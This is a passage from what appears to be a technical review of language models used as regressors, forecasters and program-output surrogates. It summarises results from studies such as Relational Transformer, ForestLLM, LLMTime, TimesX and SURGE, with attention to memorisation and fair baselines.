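### Predictions without training on the task

*Relational Transformer* (Ranjan, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2025) uses language models only as a baseline. The team trained a network with 22 million parameters on databases of linked tables, applied it to databases it had never seen, and compared it with Google's Gemma 3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

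The paper calls this setting zero-shot because the models had no training on the task, but each prompt described the database and the task, then listed records linked to the case in question. These records usually included past values of the quantity to predict.

On seven of the eight regression tasks, all three Gemma models had a negative R-squared, which is worse than always guessing the mean. Nearly all of these scores were below −0.09. The seven tasks included predicting customers' future spending on Amazon, sales of clothing items, votes for posts on Stack Exchange and adverse events in clinical trials. On the eighth task, predicting the finishing positions of Formula 1 drivers, the models scored 0.35, 0.43 and 0.52, from smallest to largest. The largest model matched the Relational Transformer and beat the average of each driver's past positions, which scored 0.38.

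Ranjan and colleagues did not test whether Gemma had memorised the race results, so the evidence is indirect. They think its training data probably included Formula 1 results, which many public websites list. Scores also rose with model size, which could mean that larger models had memorised more or that they were better at using the prompt.

Several results count against recall as the main cause. The prompts held about 14 past results for each driver on average, and the smallest Gemma did slightly worse than averaging them. The team believes that Gemma's training data also included Amazon and Stack Exchange data, yet Gemma failed on both. The paper's yes-or-no tasks are scored by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is chance level. In predicting whether a driver would finish in the top three, the largest Gemma scored 91% and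 the driver's past record scored 85%. In predicting whether a driver would fail to finish, they scored 76% and 75%, although a model that remembered the races should have known about the retirements too.

A simpler explanation is that finishing positions only run from 1 to about 30, so no reasonable answer can be very far off. Spending and sales have no such limit, so a few absurd answers can ruin R-squared. The team blames unconstrained number generation for the poor results. This explanation fits the Stack Exchange task, where every Gemma model did worse than a constant guess, even though the prompts held about 16 past values on average and predicting their mean scores 0.44.

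The Formula 1 result therefore most likely comes from a bounded output, a useful record in the prompt and perhaps some general knowledge about the drivers, and less from recall of particular races. Removing the past positions from Gemma's prompts would test this. When the team removed them from the input to the Relational Transformer, which has no prior information about individual drivers, its R-squared fell from 0.55 to −0.32. If Gemma still scored well, the information would have to come from its training. Testing it on a season after its training ended would then show whether it had memorised the results or only learned which drivers were good.

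In the same experiments, shuffling the names of tables and columns lowered the Relational Transformer's average R-squared over the eight tasks from 0.228 to 0.205, while removing the past values lowered it to −0.055. Almost all the useful information for these forecasts was in the past values.

### Four to sixteen example rows

*ForestLLM* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on ten regression tables with only 4, 8 or 16 example rows. GPT-4o, a baseline prompted directly with the rows, had an average NRMSE of 0.187, 0.187 and 0.163 as the number of rows increased. A random forest scored 0.183, 0.180 and 0.168. TabPFN, a neural network designed for small tables, scored 0.184, 0.171 and 0.151, a lower error than GPT-4o's at all three sizes.

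These averages combine very different results. With four rows, GPT-4o had about half the random forest's error on diamond prices (0.080 against 0.152) and on medical insurance costs (0.125 against 0.236). On retinol levels in blood plasma, its error was much higher than the forest's (0.331 against 0.239).

For diamonds, GPT-4o's error was 0.080 with four rows, 0.080 with eight and 0.082 with sixteen. It learned almost nothing from the extra rows, so its advantage must have come from training. The model may have used general knowledge, since plenty of text discusses how size and quality affect a diamond's price, or it may have memorised the table, which is a standard teaching example.

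To limit contamination, the team included a regression table that they say appeared after GPT-4o's training cutoff in October 2023. The task is to predict body temperature from infrared measurements.

| Example rows | GPT-4o, prompted | Random forest | TabPFN | ForestLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.129 | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.108 |
| 8 | 0.105 | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.102 |
| 16 | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.112 | 0.103 |

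On this table GPT-4o began slightly behind the random forest and improved as rows were added, ending level with it. We would expect this if its advantage on diamonds came from memorised answers, but also if it had learned more about diamonds in general than about infrared thermometers. One table can't distinguish between these explanations, and the paper dates this one to 2023, at most a few months from the training cutoff.

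ForestLLM itself uses GPT-4o only to build a small random forest, which then makes the predictions. Each decision tree in the forest splits the data repeatedly with rules such as "age above 50". An ordinary algorithm chooses the rules that best separate the known outputs, which is unreliable when only four are known. GPT-4o instead chooses the split that seems to make most sense given the column names, the example rows and a summary of rows whose outputs are hidden. It also sets the number that each branch predicts.

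The average NRMSE was 0.147, 0.140 and 0.133, 20% below the random forest with four rows and 12% below TabPFN with sixteen. The finished forest also takes almost no compute to query, so an optimiser could score thousands of candidates without calling the language model again. However, GPT-4o's choices can carry memorised information about a public table into the forest, so the method doesn't remove the contamination problem.

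The comparison with a simulator is also imperfect because ForestLLM used the inputs of all the remaining rows, without their outputs. In a real table, these inputs show which combinations occur naturally. An analyst can generate any number of untried simulator inputs, but their distribution reflects only the analyst's choices, not how the system behaves.

### More examples, or training

Su and Lease tested whether many examples help more than a few, using prompts with 128 examples and four open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models scored how similar two sentences are, how good a translation is, and how good a piece of statistical code is. None of these tasks involves a simulator, but all require a number as the answer.

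Going from no examples in the prompt to 128 lowered the average NRMSE from 0.251 to 0.222, but the correlation between predicted and true scores also fell, from 0.55 to 0.52. The models seem to have learned the range of the scores from the examples, but not how to tell good items from bad ones. When searching for the best candidate, ranking matters more than range. The longer prompts also made prediction about ten times slower.

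The paper's own method, RELISH, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small additional network on its internal activations. The network updates a learned summary vector three times, using the activations for every token in the input, and a final linear step turns the vector into a number. This reduced the NRMSE to 0.126 and raised the correlation to 0.73, and it avoids the slowdown because the prompt contains no examples. But five of the six training sets had more than 5,000 labelled items, and the sixth had 321. With fewer than 256, a method that fine-tunes the language model itself did best. Neither option is much use to someone who can run a simulator only twenty times, unless data from related problems can stand in for the missing runs.

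OmniPred (2024), by Xingyou Song and colleagues, was an early attempt to train a language model as a general-purpose regressor. It writes the predicted number as text and is trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. Su and Lease warn that large-scale training of this kind needs huge proprietary datasets, such as telemetry logs. A successor, the Regression Language Model of Akhauri and colleagues (2025), predicts properties of computer code.

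Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, compared that successor with newer training methods. They also tested prompting and training on molecules, each written as a line of text that encodes its structure. One dataset, ESOL, contains measured water solubilities on a logarithmic scale. The test molecules have different core structures from the training ones, so a model can't succeed just by copying values from closely related training molecules.

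Prompted with examples, Qwen3-4B had a root mean squared error of 2.133 on ESOL, or a factor of about 136. Reinforcement learning with the team's new reward reduced the error to 0.871, or a factor of about seven. Ordinary fine-tuning had already reduced it to 0.881, so the new reward added little here. Uni-Mol, a specialised model that uses the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, had an error of 0.788. ESOL has been part of a public benchmark since 2018, so Qwen's training text may well have included it. The prompted model still did badly, which suggests that a model may be unable to reproduce the values in a table even if it has read it.

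The table below lists these results. The studies use different measures, so each result can be compared only with the baseline in its own row.

| Study and model | Data in the prompt | Training for the task | Baseline | Language model's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nafar and colleagues, three models | 10 named rows | None | Ridge regression and random forest | Generally lower squared error than both |
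| Ranjan and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B, Formula 1 | About 14 past positions | None | R² 0.38 (average of past positions) | R² 0.52 |
| Ranjan and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B, Stack Exchange | About 16 past values | None | R² 0.44 (average of past values) | R² below −0.09 |
| Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o prompted directly | 16 rows | None | NRMSE 0.168 (random forest) | NRMSE 0.163 |
| Yang and colleagues, ForestLLM | 16 rows, while building the forest | None for GPT-4o | NRMSE 0.168 (random forest) | NRMSE 0.133 |
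| Su and Lease, prompted models | 128 examples | None | NRMSE 0.251 (no examples) | NRMSE 0.222 |
| Su and Lease, RELISH | No examples | Small added network | NRMSE 0.189 (fine-tuned to write the number) | NRMSE 0.126 |
| Park and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, ESOL | Examples | None | Error 0.788 (Uni-Mol) | Error 2.133 |
| Park and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, ESOL | No examples | Reinforcement learning | Error 0.788 (Uni-Mol) | Error 0.871 |

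### Training the error bars as well

The new reward of Park and colleagues matters more for uncertainty than for the predictions. Reinforcement learning for regression usually samples several answers to the same question and rewards each for being close to the truth. This pushes the answers towards the same number even when the model has good reason to be unsure, so their spread is no longer a useful error bar.

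The team instead scores the whole set of $K$ answers $p_1, \dots, p_K$ against the true value $y$:

$$R = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k - y| + \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K} |p_k - p_l|.$$

The first term penalises distance from the truth and the second rewards spread. On average, the score is highest when the answers have the same distribution as the real outcomes. Each answer's reward is the score of the full set minus the score of the set without that answer.

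In the paper's example, the true value is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. The full set scores −0.89. Without the 3 it would score −1.00, and without either the 4 or the 8 it would score −1.25. Each answer's reward is the amount it adds to the score, which is 0.11 for the 3 and 0.36 each for the 4 and the 8. A reward based on squared error would be lowest for the 8, which is furthest from the true value. Here the 8 gets the same reward as the 4, the closest answer, because it is the only answer above the true value.

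To test calibration, the team built 90% intervals from the spread of the answers, with the same standard variance correction for every method. They then measured how far the share of true values inside the intervals was from 90%, averaged over five datasets. The gap was 15 percentage points for ordinary fine-tuning, 42 for reinforcement learning with squared error, and 3 for the new reward. The squared-error model's intervals were so narrow that they missed the true value about half the time.

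The spread of the answers also tracked the size of the actual error across inputs more closely than with the other two methods, which is the property an optimiser needs.

The new reward also improved accuracy, though by less. It significantly lowered the error on two other molecular datasets, but Uni-Mol remained well ahead on both. A model trained with it to predict how long graphics-card programs take to run reached a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true times, against 0.60 for the larger Regression Language Model and 0.23 for Qwen3-4B with examples in the prompt. That task had 6,000 training examples, far more than a budget of ten or twenty runs could supply.

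## Forecasting time series from digits in a prompt

Forecasting is the numerical prediction task on which researchers have most often tested language models without further training. It suits the models because a series such as monthly sales is already a sequence, which a model can continue as it would text. Data are plentiful (the Monash archive alone has more than 400,000 series), and forecasts can be checked once the actual values are known.

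Forecasting from a prompt resembles emulating a simulator in that past results go into the prompt, the weights stay fixed, and the prediction needs an error bar. But in forecasting the only input is time, and the observations are usually evenly spaced, so their order carries most of the information, whereas the order of simulator runs means nothing. A forecaster always predicts beyond the last observation, while an emulator mostly predicts between runs that the analyst chose. A series often has hundreds of noisy observations, while a slow simulator may supply ten or twenty exact ones. Success at forecasting therefore shows that a model can find a pattern in numbers, but not that it can relate several inputs to an output. The two tasks are most alike when a simulator computes a quantity minute by minute and the surrogate has to finish a run that the analyst stopped early.

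### LLMTime

LLMTime, which Gruver and colleagues built on GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 70B in 2023, started the debate over forecasting from digits in a prompt. It writes rescaled values as plain digits, draws about 20 continuations and takes the median at each future step.

The team tested it on three public collections:

- **Darts:** eight single series, such as monthly airline passengers and sunspot counts, with the last 20% of each as the test.
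- **Monash:** 19 datasets from the archive, including hospital, traffic and tourism data.
- **Informer:** five large datasets with many parallel series, such as electricity use and weather, with 96 or 192 steps to forecast.

The baselines included a GP, neural networks trained on each dataset, and ARIMA, a decades-old statistical method that predicts each value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent errors. LLMTime ranked first or second on every collection by average mean absolute error. On the individual Informer datasets, however, it was sometimes the best method and sometimes the worst.

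On Darts, the advantage was larger when the team scored whole distributions, using the likelihood and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS is the reinforcement-learning reward from the previous section with its sign reversed, so lower is better. LLMTime also kept most of its likelihood when the team cut the history to a small fraction of its length, while the trained baselines got worse quickly.

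Some of the Darts series appear in many textbooks and software manuals, so GPT-3 may have seen them. Gruver and colleagues considered memorisation unlikely, because their digit format is unusual and few datasets appear often enough to be memorised. They also tested three series recorded after GPT-3's cutoff in September 2021, holding back the last 30 values of each. GPT-3 matched or beat the baselines. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection*, later published mean absolute errors for the same three series:

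| Series | LLMTime | ARIMA | Convolutional network | GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul traffic, hourly | 0.330 | 0.310 | 0.304 | 0.385 |
| TSMC share price, daily | 0.016 | 0.584 | 0.039 | 0.108 |
| Turkish power use, daily | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.103 |

LLMTime did well when it could not have recalled the answers, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation. But three series is a small sample, and the share price is a poor test of skill because repeating the last price is hard to beat over 30 days. An ARIMA error of 0.584 also suggests that the baseline failed altogether.

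### Simple and repeating patterns

Gruver and colleagues think that language models forecast well because they are biased towards simple rules and repetition. Any list of numbers fits many rules, and a forecaster that picks a needlessly complicated one will extrapolate badly. To test this, they generated 200 noisy points from $x + \cos x$ and had a program search for formulas to fit the first 140. The formulas ranged from a straight line to nested sines and cosines. GPT-3 gave the highest likelihood to continuations from formulas of intermediate complexity, which fitted well without being convoluted.

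The link to repetition is more direct, because copying earlier values is how one would forecast a seasonal series. After 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6, a model that copies what followed last time will write 1.0. Continuing a linear trend such as 0.2, 1.6, 3.0, 4.4 takes only one addition per step.

Combining a trend with a cycle is harder, since the model has to find the earlier cycle and add the trend before it writes the next digits. GPT-3 managed this only sometimes, and failed on a straight line plus a cosine. GPT-4 was more consistent on such synthetic patterns but forecast the real Darts series worse than GPT-3 did. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's tokeniser as well as the chatbot training mentioned earlier. The chat versions of LLaMA-2 also forecast markedly worse than the originals.

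The ability to forecast a series also seems to be largely separate from the ability to describe its pattern in words. The team gave GPT-4 the code for eleven functions and asked which of them had produced a given series. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy well above chance, but the model never identified three of the functions.

### Signals that never quite repeat

If copying earlier cycles explains much of the success, a signal with no exact cycle should be hard to forecast. Cao and Wang (2024), in *An Evaluation of Standard Statistical Models and LLMs on Time Series Forecasting*, tried one such signal, $\cos(2\pi t) + \cos(2t)$. The periods of its two waves have no common multiple, so the sum nearly repeats but never does so exactly. Cao and Wang ran LLMTime on GPT-3.5, giving it 400 points and asking for the next 100.

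| Standard deviation of added noise | LLMTime, mean squared error | ARIMA, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.776 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.781 | 0.039 |
| 0.2 | 1.129 | 0.171 |
| 0.3 | 1.410 | 1.182 |
| 0.4 | 2.004 | 0.591 |

The two cosines have a combined variance of 1, so a forecaster that always predicted zero would score about 1 plus the noise variance. LLMTime did only a little better than that without noise, and did worse once the noise reached 0.2. However, the test favours ARIMA, because each value of a sum of two cosines is an exact weighted sum of the previous four. ARIMA's errors rise and fall erratically as the noise increases, so each figure probably comes from very few runs.

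Cao and Wang also found that LLMTime could continue a noisy sine wave but not the same wave with a linear trend added, much as Gruver and colleagues had found with GPT-3. On 18 real series from Darts and Monash, ARIMA had a lower squared error than LLMTime on 13. For airline passengers, the typical error was about 102,000 passengers a month for LLMTime and 49,000 for ARIMA. These results conflict with the original rankings, but the model is different, and squared error gives extra weight to large misses such as the sudden drop at the end of LLMTime's passenger forecast.

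### A linear model trained on the prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*, argued that LLMTime had been tested against weak baselines. They also compared it with recent neural networks and two linear models, DLinear-S and RLinear-S, which learn only from the history in the language model's prompt.

A history of 384 values is enough because the linear model learns from overlapping windows. Each window pairs 96 consecutive values with the 96 that follow, which gives 193 training examples per series, or 1,351 for a dataset with seven parallel series. The fitted model then predicts 96 steps ahead, and a second pass extends the forecast to 192. The table shows the mean absolute error on three Informer datasets: sensor readings from electrical equipment (ETTm2), exchange rates, and weather.

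| Method | ETTm2 | Exchange rates | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with LLMTime's prompt | 0.232 | 0.360 | 0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with LLMTime's prompt | 0.246 | 0.465 | 0.166 |
| ARIMA | 0.340 | 0.346 | 0.310 |
| DLinear-S | 0.204 | 0.230 | 0.164 |
| RLinear-S | 0.182 | 0.257 | 0.139 |

GPT-4o beat ARIMA on two of the three datasets, but both linear models beat GPT-4o on all three and took less time, even counting their training. These results cover only the final window of each series, as in LLMTime's own tests. Over the whole test period, with one main variable per dataset, GPT-4o's error on ETTm2 was 0.339, against 0.146 for DLinear-S.

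The comparison isn't perfectly equal, because the linear models are trained on windows pooled from all the parallel series in a dataset, whereas the language model is given one series at a time. Still, anyone with the prompt's data could train the linear models in moments, so a language model's forecasts should at least beat theirs.

Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature didn't close the gap. Asking GPT-4o to reason first raised its ETTm2 error from 0.232 to 0.282, and doubling the history to 768 values raised it to 0.330. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, from 1.0 to 0.1 more than doubled the error, to 0.526.

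### Noise that hurts and noise that helps

Park and colleagues blame noise for the poor results. GPT-4 continued several mathematical functions almost perfectly. When the team added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to values between 0 and 1, the forecasts became much worse. They then corrupted eight real series in three ways and measured the mean absolute error:

| Method | Original | Random noise | Constant offsets | Missing values |
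|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.733 | 0.785 | 0.912 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.701 | 0.887 | 0.818 | 0.846 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.721 | 1.031 | 0.897 | 1.000 |
| DLinear-S | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.711 |

The linear model hardly changed. Random noise raised GPT-4's error by only 5% but the smaller Llama's by 43%, so sensitivity varies a lot between models. The result for missing values seems to contradict Gruver and colleagues, who found that LLaMA-2 70B coped well with gaps. The format may explain the difference. LLMTime wrote "NaN" (not a number) for each missing value, while Park and colleagues used a constant, often a zero that a model can't tell from a real measurement.

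Yin and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their method adds random noise to the series before turning it into text, usually between 0.1% and 5% of the series' standard deviation. It makes several noisy versions, gets a forecast from each and takes the median. On the Istanbul traffic series, the error fell from LLMTime's 0.330 to 0.181. Across nine models and five noise levels on one benchmark, noise improved accuracy in 42 of 45 cases.

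Both findings can be true, because the two teams use noise differently. Park and colleagues add noise to the history once and take the median of five forecasts from that one prompt, while Yin and colleagues add new noise for each forecast. Suppose the exact digits in a prompt cause an error in the forecast, and slightly different digits would cause a different one. Repeated sampling from one prompt can't remove that error, but averaging over prompts with different digits can.

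A simple model makes this concrete. Let $A$ be the error variance that all prompts share, $B$ the part that depends on the exact digits, $C$ the extra error from the added noise, and $S$ the randomness of sampling. With $n$ forecasts, and averages in place of medians, the variances are roughly:

- one clean prompt, sampled $n$ times: $A + B + S/n$
- one noisy prompt, sampled $n$ times: $A + B + C + S/n$
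- $n$ prompts with different noise: $A + (B + C + S)/n$

If all four parts equal 1 and $n$ is 5, the totals are 2.2, 3.2 and 1.6. Noise in a single prompt makes forecasts worse, while different noise in each of several prompts improves them. On this account, the two papers describe the same weakness, that forecasts depend too much on the exact digits. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead suspect that the noise interacts with the way each method writes numbers. Comparing one noisy prompt with many, at the same noise level and in the same format, would distinguish the two explanations.

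The size of Yin and colleagues' gains is less certain than their direction. Their main tables report the best result over all noise levels, and the gains look partly random from one level to the next. As the noise increased, GPT-4's improvement on the benchmark was 23%, −2%, 11%, 29% and 3%. The tables also include no simple linear model for comparison.

Their mathematical argument doesn't help either. They conclude that noise lowers the average of the forecast minus the true value, but this difference is signed, so lowering it would worsen a forecast that is already too low. Still, for a surrogate, using several slightly altered prompts is probably better than drawing several samples from one prompt, much as averaging over different orders of the data helps.

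### Does the language model contribute anything?

Some forecasting systems use a language model without writing any digits. They convert stretches of the series directly into the model's internal representation and train small layers added around the model. Tan and colleagues (2024) tested several of these systems by removing or replacing the language model and keeping the rest. Accuracy stayed the same or improved, according to the survey by Xu and colleagues.

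This is strong evidence against those systems, since the trained layers evidently produced the forecasts. It is weaker evidence against LLMTime, which has no such layers and can't forecast without the language model. Xu and colleagues add that the benchmarks contained almost nothing but numbers, so the models had little chance to use their knowledge of language. They propose varying both the number format and whether a language model is present in the same experiment, on tasks where text matters, and report that nobody has yet done so.

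### Dedicated time-series models

Since 2023, the strongest competitors to prompted language models have been models trained on huge collections of time series instead of text. Chronos turns scaled values into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and learns to continue the sequence. TimesFM groups neighbouring values into patches and predicts the next ones. Like a prompted language model, both can forecast a new series without further training. Time-series models are also far smaller than leading language models. Xu and colleagues list recent ones with 2.6 million to 8.3 billion parameters, and conclude that current evidence doesn't show that language models extrapolate numbers better.

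*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces TimesX, a benchmark that compares the two kinds of model directly. It has 190 series in 19 domains, including weekly Google search trends, daily commodity prices and exchange rates. Each comes with text about the series, upcoming holidays, related series and recent news events. The models receive 96 past values and forecast the next 12, and the language models also receive the text.

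The score divides each method's average error by that of a seasonal naive rule, which repeats the values from one season earlier, and then takes the geometric mean of the ratios. Lower scores are better.

| Method | What it receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive rule | Numbers | 1.000 |
| Moirai-2.0 (time-series model) | Numbers | 0.722 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Numbers and text | 0.708 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Numbers and text | 0.650 |
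| TimesFM-2.5 (time-series model) | Numbers | 0.645 |
| GPT-4o | Numbers and text | 0.643 |
| Average of TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2.0 | Numbers | 0.668 |
| Average of TimesFM-2.5 and GPT-4o | Numbers and text | 0.627 |
| Average of TimesFM-2.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Numbers and text | 0.619 |

Even with the extra information, the best language model was only about as accurate as the best time-series model. Simple averages of TimesFM and a language model did best. Averaging TimesFM with another time-series model gave worse forecasts than TimesFM alone, so the gain doesn't come just from combining two forecasts. A language model evidently makes different mistakes from TimesFM, and these partly cancel out.

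More elaborate combinations did worse. Liu and colleagues had Gemini revise TimesFM's forecast as text (0.653) or by writing code (0.713). Neither method beat TimesFM alone, and the revisions produced more extreme errors. When the team showed Gemini one past example and told it that it could leave the forecast unchanged, text revision improved enough to slightly beat the simple average on a smaller set of cases (0.707 against 0.712).

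All three language models had a lower CRPS than the time-series models, meaning they estimated uncertainty better. This matters when you need error bars. In an early test, the reasoning models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear advantage in accuracy. All these models are several generations old, so the exact ranking may have changed.

The scores above use only forecasts starting in July 2024 or later, after the models' knowledge cutoff. On 120 search-trend series, Gemini beat TimesFM before the cutoff but lost to it afterwards. Gemini's error rose from 0.514 to 0.594 and DeepSeek's from 0.606 to 0.681, while TimesFM's rose only from 0.563 to 0.573. As with public tables, the advantage on older data could come from memorised values or from general knowledge of what happened, and neither helps to forecast the future.

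### What a "zero-shot" score leaves out

All these methods count as zero-shot, although they use very different information. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting*, point out that the label rules out only updating the model's weights on the target series. They distinguish three sources of evidence: what a language model learned from text, what a time-series model learned from other series, and examples that a system retrieves at prediction time. They also propose four questions to ask about any score, and the studies above show why each matters.

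- **How does the model receive the series?** As the spaces between LLMTime's digits showed, a change of format can look like a change in ability.
- **What does the score measure?** On Park and colleagues' eight original series, GPT-4 beat DLinear-S on absolute error (0.696 against 0.707) but lost on squared error (0.953 against 0.889).
- **What else does the model know at prediction time?** GPT-4o reads about holidays and news in TimesX, while TimesFM sees only numbers.
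- **How much computation does the forecast take?** LLMTime draws 20 samples per forecast, and a linear model needs a moment's training.

Kong and colleagues want benchmarks to rank methods separately by the information they may use, and to include tests that remove one source of information at a time. Their paper is a proposal with no new measurements, and its checklist covers tuning in less detail. Gruver and colleagues chose GPT-3's scaling and precision by testing them on the last part of each known history, which is legitimate but gives the method more help than "zero-shot" suggests.

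### When text earns a language model its place

TimesX also shows which text helps. Gemini scored 0.787 when it was given only a short description of the series. Adding dates and holidays improved the score to 0.670. Adding either news events or summaries of related series to the dates gave no further gain (0.674 in both cases), but adding both improved it to 0.650. About 85% of the total improvement came from dates and holidays. Many conventional models can also take these as inputs, so this part of the gain doesn't require a language model.

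The remaining 15% is harder to get any other way. Liu and colleagues' system of AI agents, which finds, checks and dates the news events, costs about $0.70 per series for every three months of news. That is trivial for a currency desk, but may not be for a retailer with a million products.

The value of text also depends on the domain. On shopping searches, which are affected by holidays and sales, Gemini ranked first of 13 methods and TimesFM seventh. On exchange rates and three groups of raw and specialised materials, Gemini ranked third or fourth and TimesFM between eighth and tenth. The team attributes this to policy decisions that appear in the news before they affect the numbers. TimesFM did better on most of the other search trends, where past values already contain the useful pattern.

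Liu and colleagues ran the same three methods on TimesX and on an earlier benchmark, *Context is Key*. On *Context is Key*, Gemini was far ahead of TimesFM, and Gemini revising TimesFM's forecast with code was better still, but on TimesX that order reversed. The text in *Context is Key* is synthetic and often contains almost exactly the change that the forecast needs, so the model only has to follow the instruction. Real news is vaguer. For example, a report that oil producers have extended their production cuts doesn't give next week's price.

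A language model is therefore worth using when the available text contains a fact that will change the series but isn't yet reflected in its past values. A more precise description of the effect gives a larger gain. With numbers alone, a linear model or a dedicated time-series model takes less compute and is usually at least as accurate. Relevant text is usually vague, and in that case averaging the language model's forecast with a dedicated model's is safer than using the language model to revise the dedicated model's forecast.

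## Predicting a program's or simulator's output without running it

Unlike a forecaster, which starts from past values, a language model that replaces a program outright may have only the source code and one input. Some researchers prompt a general-purpose model with a program and ask what it will print. Others use a language model as one part of a larger model, which they train on thousands of simulator runs.

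### SURGE

In *SURGE*, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2025) tested 21 models, nearly all from 2024, on 1,160 problems. They stripped the code of comments and checks that could give away the answers.

| Group | Problems | What the model predicts | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in seven languages | 150 | Printed output | Exact match |
| Competition problems | 150 | Printed output | Exact match |
| Whole repositories | 60 | Output of larger programs, some with several files | Exact match or text similarity |
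| Scientific computing | 150 | Results of differential equations, optimisation and signal processing | Mostly relative error |
| Slow algorithms | 150 | Results of matrix calculations, sorting, searching, random simulation and text matching | Relative error, exact match or rank correlation |
| Buggy code | 150 | Error message | Overlap with the real message |
| Compiler-dependent C++ | 200 | Output under stated compiler settings | Overlap with the real output |
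| Formal proofs | 150 | Whether the proof checker Lean accepts the proof, and its error messages if not | Verdict, error location and overlap |

Each model answered directly, with step-by-step reasoning, and with reasoning after a few worked examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest, averaged only 59.5 out of 100 with reasoning. The table shows the scores for the two groups most similar to surrogate modelling.

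| Model | Scientific: direct | Reasoning | Reasoning and examples | Slow: direct | Reasoning | Reasoning and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.6 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 35.3 | 40.7 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.7 | 57.6 | 66.0 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 38.6 |
| Qwen-Max | 57.0 | 61.8 | 62.3 | 35.4 | 36.7 | 37.9 |
| GPT-4o | 53.2 | 48.6 | 59.7 | 34.4 | 28.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.7 | 43.9 | 61.0 | 30.2 | 29.8 | 30.3 |
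| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4 | 32.7 | 47.9 | 15.5 | 18.2 | 22.3 |

Reasoning helped much more on short programs. It raised GPT-4o's score on the first group's Python problems from 60 to 92, but lowered its scores on scientific computing and slow algorithms. Without reasoning, the top four models all scored about 35 on slow algorithms, perhaps because they solved the same easy cases. One printed example is a binary search for −771 in a list whose smallest number is −334, so the answer is obviously "not found".

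Stronger models did not always score higher. Half of the Lean proofs were correct, so accepting every proof would have scored about 50, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 18 and 34. Lyu and colleagues explain that the stronger models tended to look for errors and often rejected sound proofs.

### Scientific questions that need no simulation

A score of about 60 on scientific computing looks respectable, but it doesn't show that a model can stand in for a simulation. Lyu and colleagues print five example questions from this group, and a reader can answer all five without simulating anything:

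- Two programs use gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill, to minimise $(x-3)^2 + 5$. Both print 3.000, which is plain from the formula.
- One program looks for the point on the line $x + y = 1$ that is closest to the origin. It prints 0.5 and 0.5.
- One program follows exponential decay from 12 for so long that it prints 0.0000.
- One program simulates heat in a rod but prints only the positions of the grid points, which are evenly spaced from 0 to 36.

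One of the gradient-descent questions also has a misleading command. It specifies a step size of 0.001 and at most 100 steps, which would leave the search at −7.64. But the program never passes these settings to the search, which uses its defaults and reaches 3.000. A model could therefore answer correctly by knowing only where the minimum is, even though carefully applying the stated settings would give the wrong answer.

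The group also has harder questions, including a family in which gradient descent follows the narrow curved valley of the Rosenbrock function, so the result depends on the starting point and step size. The published scores don't separate these from the easy questions. The scores are also hard to interpret because relative error, the size of the miss divided by the true value, is undefined when the true value is zero, as in the decay example. The definition also doesn't include a rule for converting an error into a score out of 100, so a score of 60 can't be read as "within 40%".

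### Right algorithm, wrong number

Lyu and colleagues analysed the errors of four models on the competition problems only. They defined seven types of error and had a language model label each wrong answer. When the models answered directly, the most common error was an inaccurate final calculation. With reasoning, most types of error became rarer, and mistakes in the intermediate steps were the most common. The models also often misread the code. The two Llama models made more conceptual mistakes than Claude or GPT-4o.

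Lyu and colleagues found that models could explain the goal and method of a travelling-salesman program but often failed to predict its output. The program takes a list of cities, tries every possible order and prints the length of the shortest route.

One reason this is hard is the amount of calculation. With ten cities and a fixed starting point, there are 362,880 possible orders, and each needs nine distances, so the program computes about 3.3 million distances, too many for a model to write out. A model could instead compare a few sensible routes, but it would still have to pick the right one and add up nine square roots correctly.

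The program also differs from the textbook problem because its route doesn't return to the first city. In one printed example with three cities, the program's answer is 13.65, while the round trip is 21.51 long. A model that relied on the textbook definition would give a precise and plausible but wrong number.

### Programs that run for more than a second

Lyu and colleagues timed the programs in the slow group, some of which take hours, and found that the models' accuracy fell as running time rose. On programs that ran for more than a second, even the best models struggled to get a single answer right.

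The models in SURGE got answers right mainly for programs that run quickly. This is a serious problem for a surrogate, which saves time only if the program is slower than the model. If the model takes ten seconds to answer, running a program that finishes in a tenth of a second is a hundred times faster and always correct. Replacing a 12-hour simulation with the model would save nearly all of that time.

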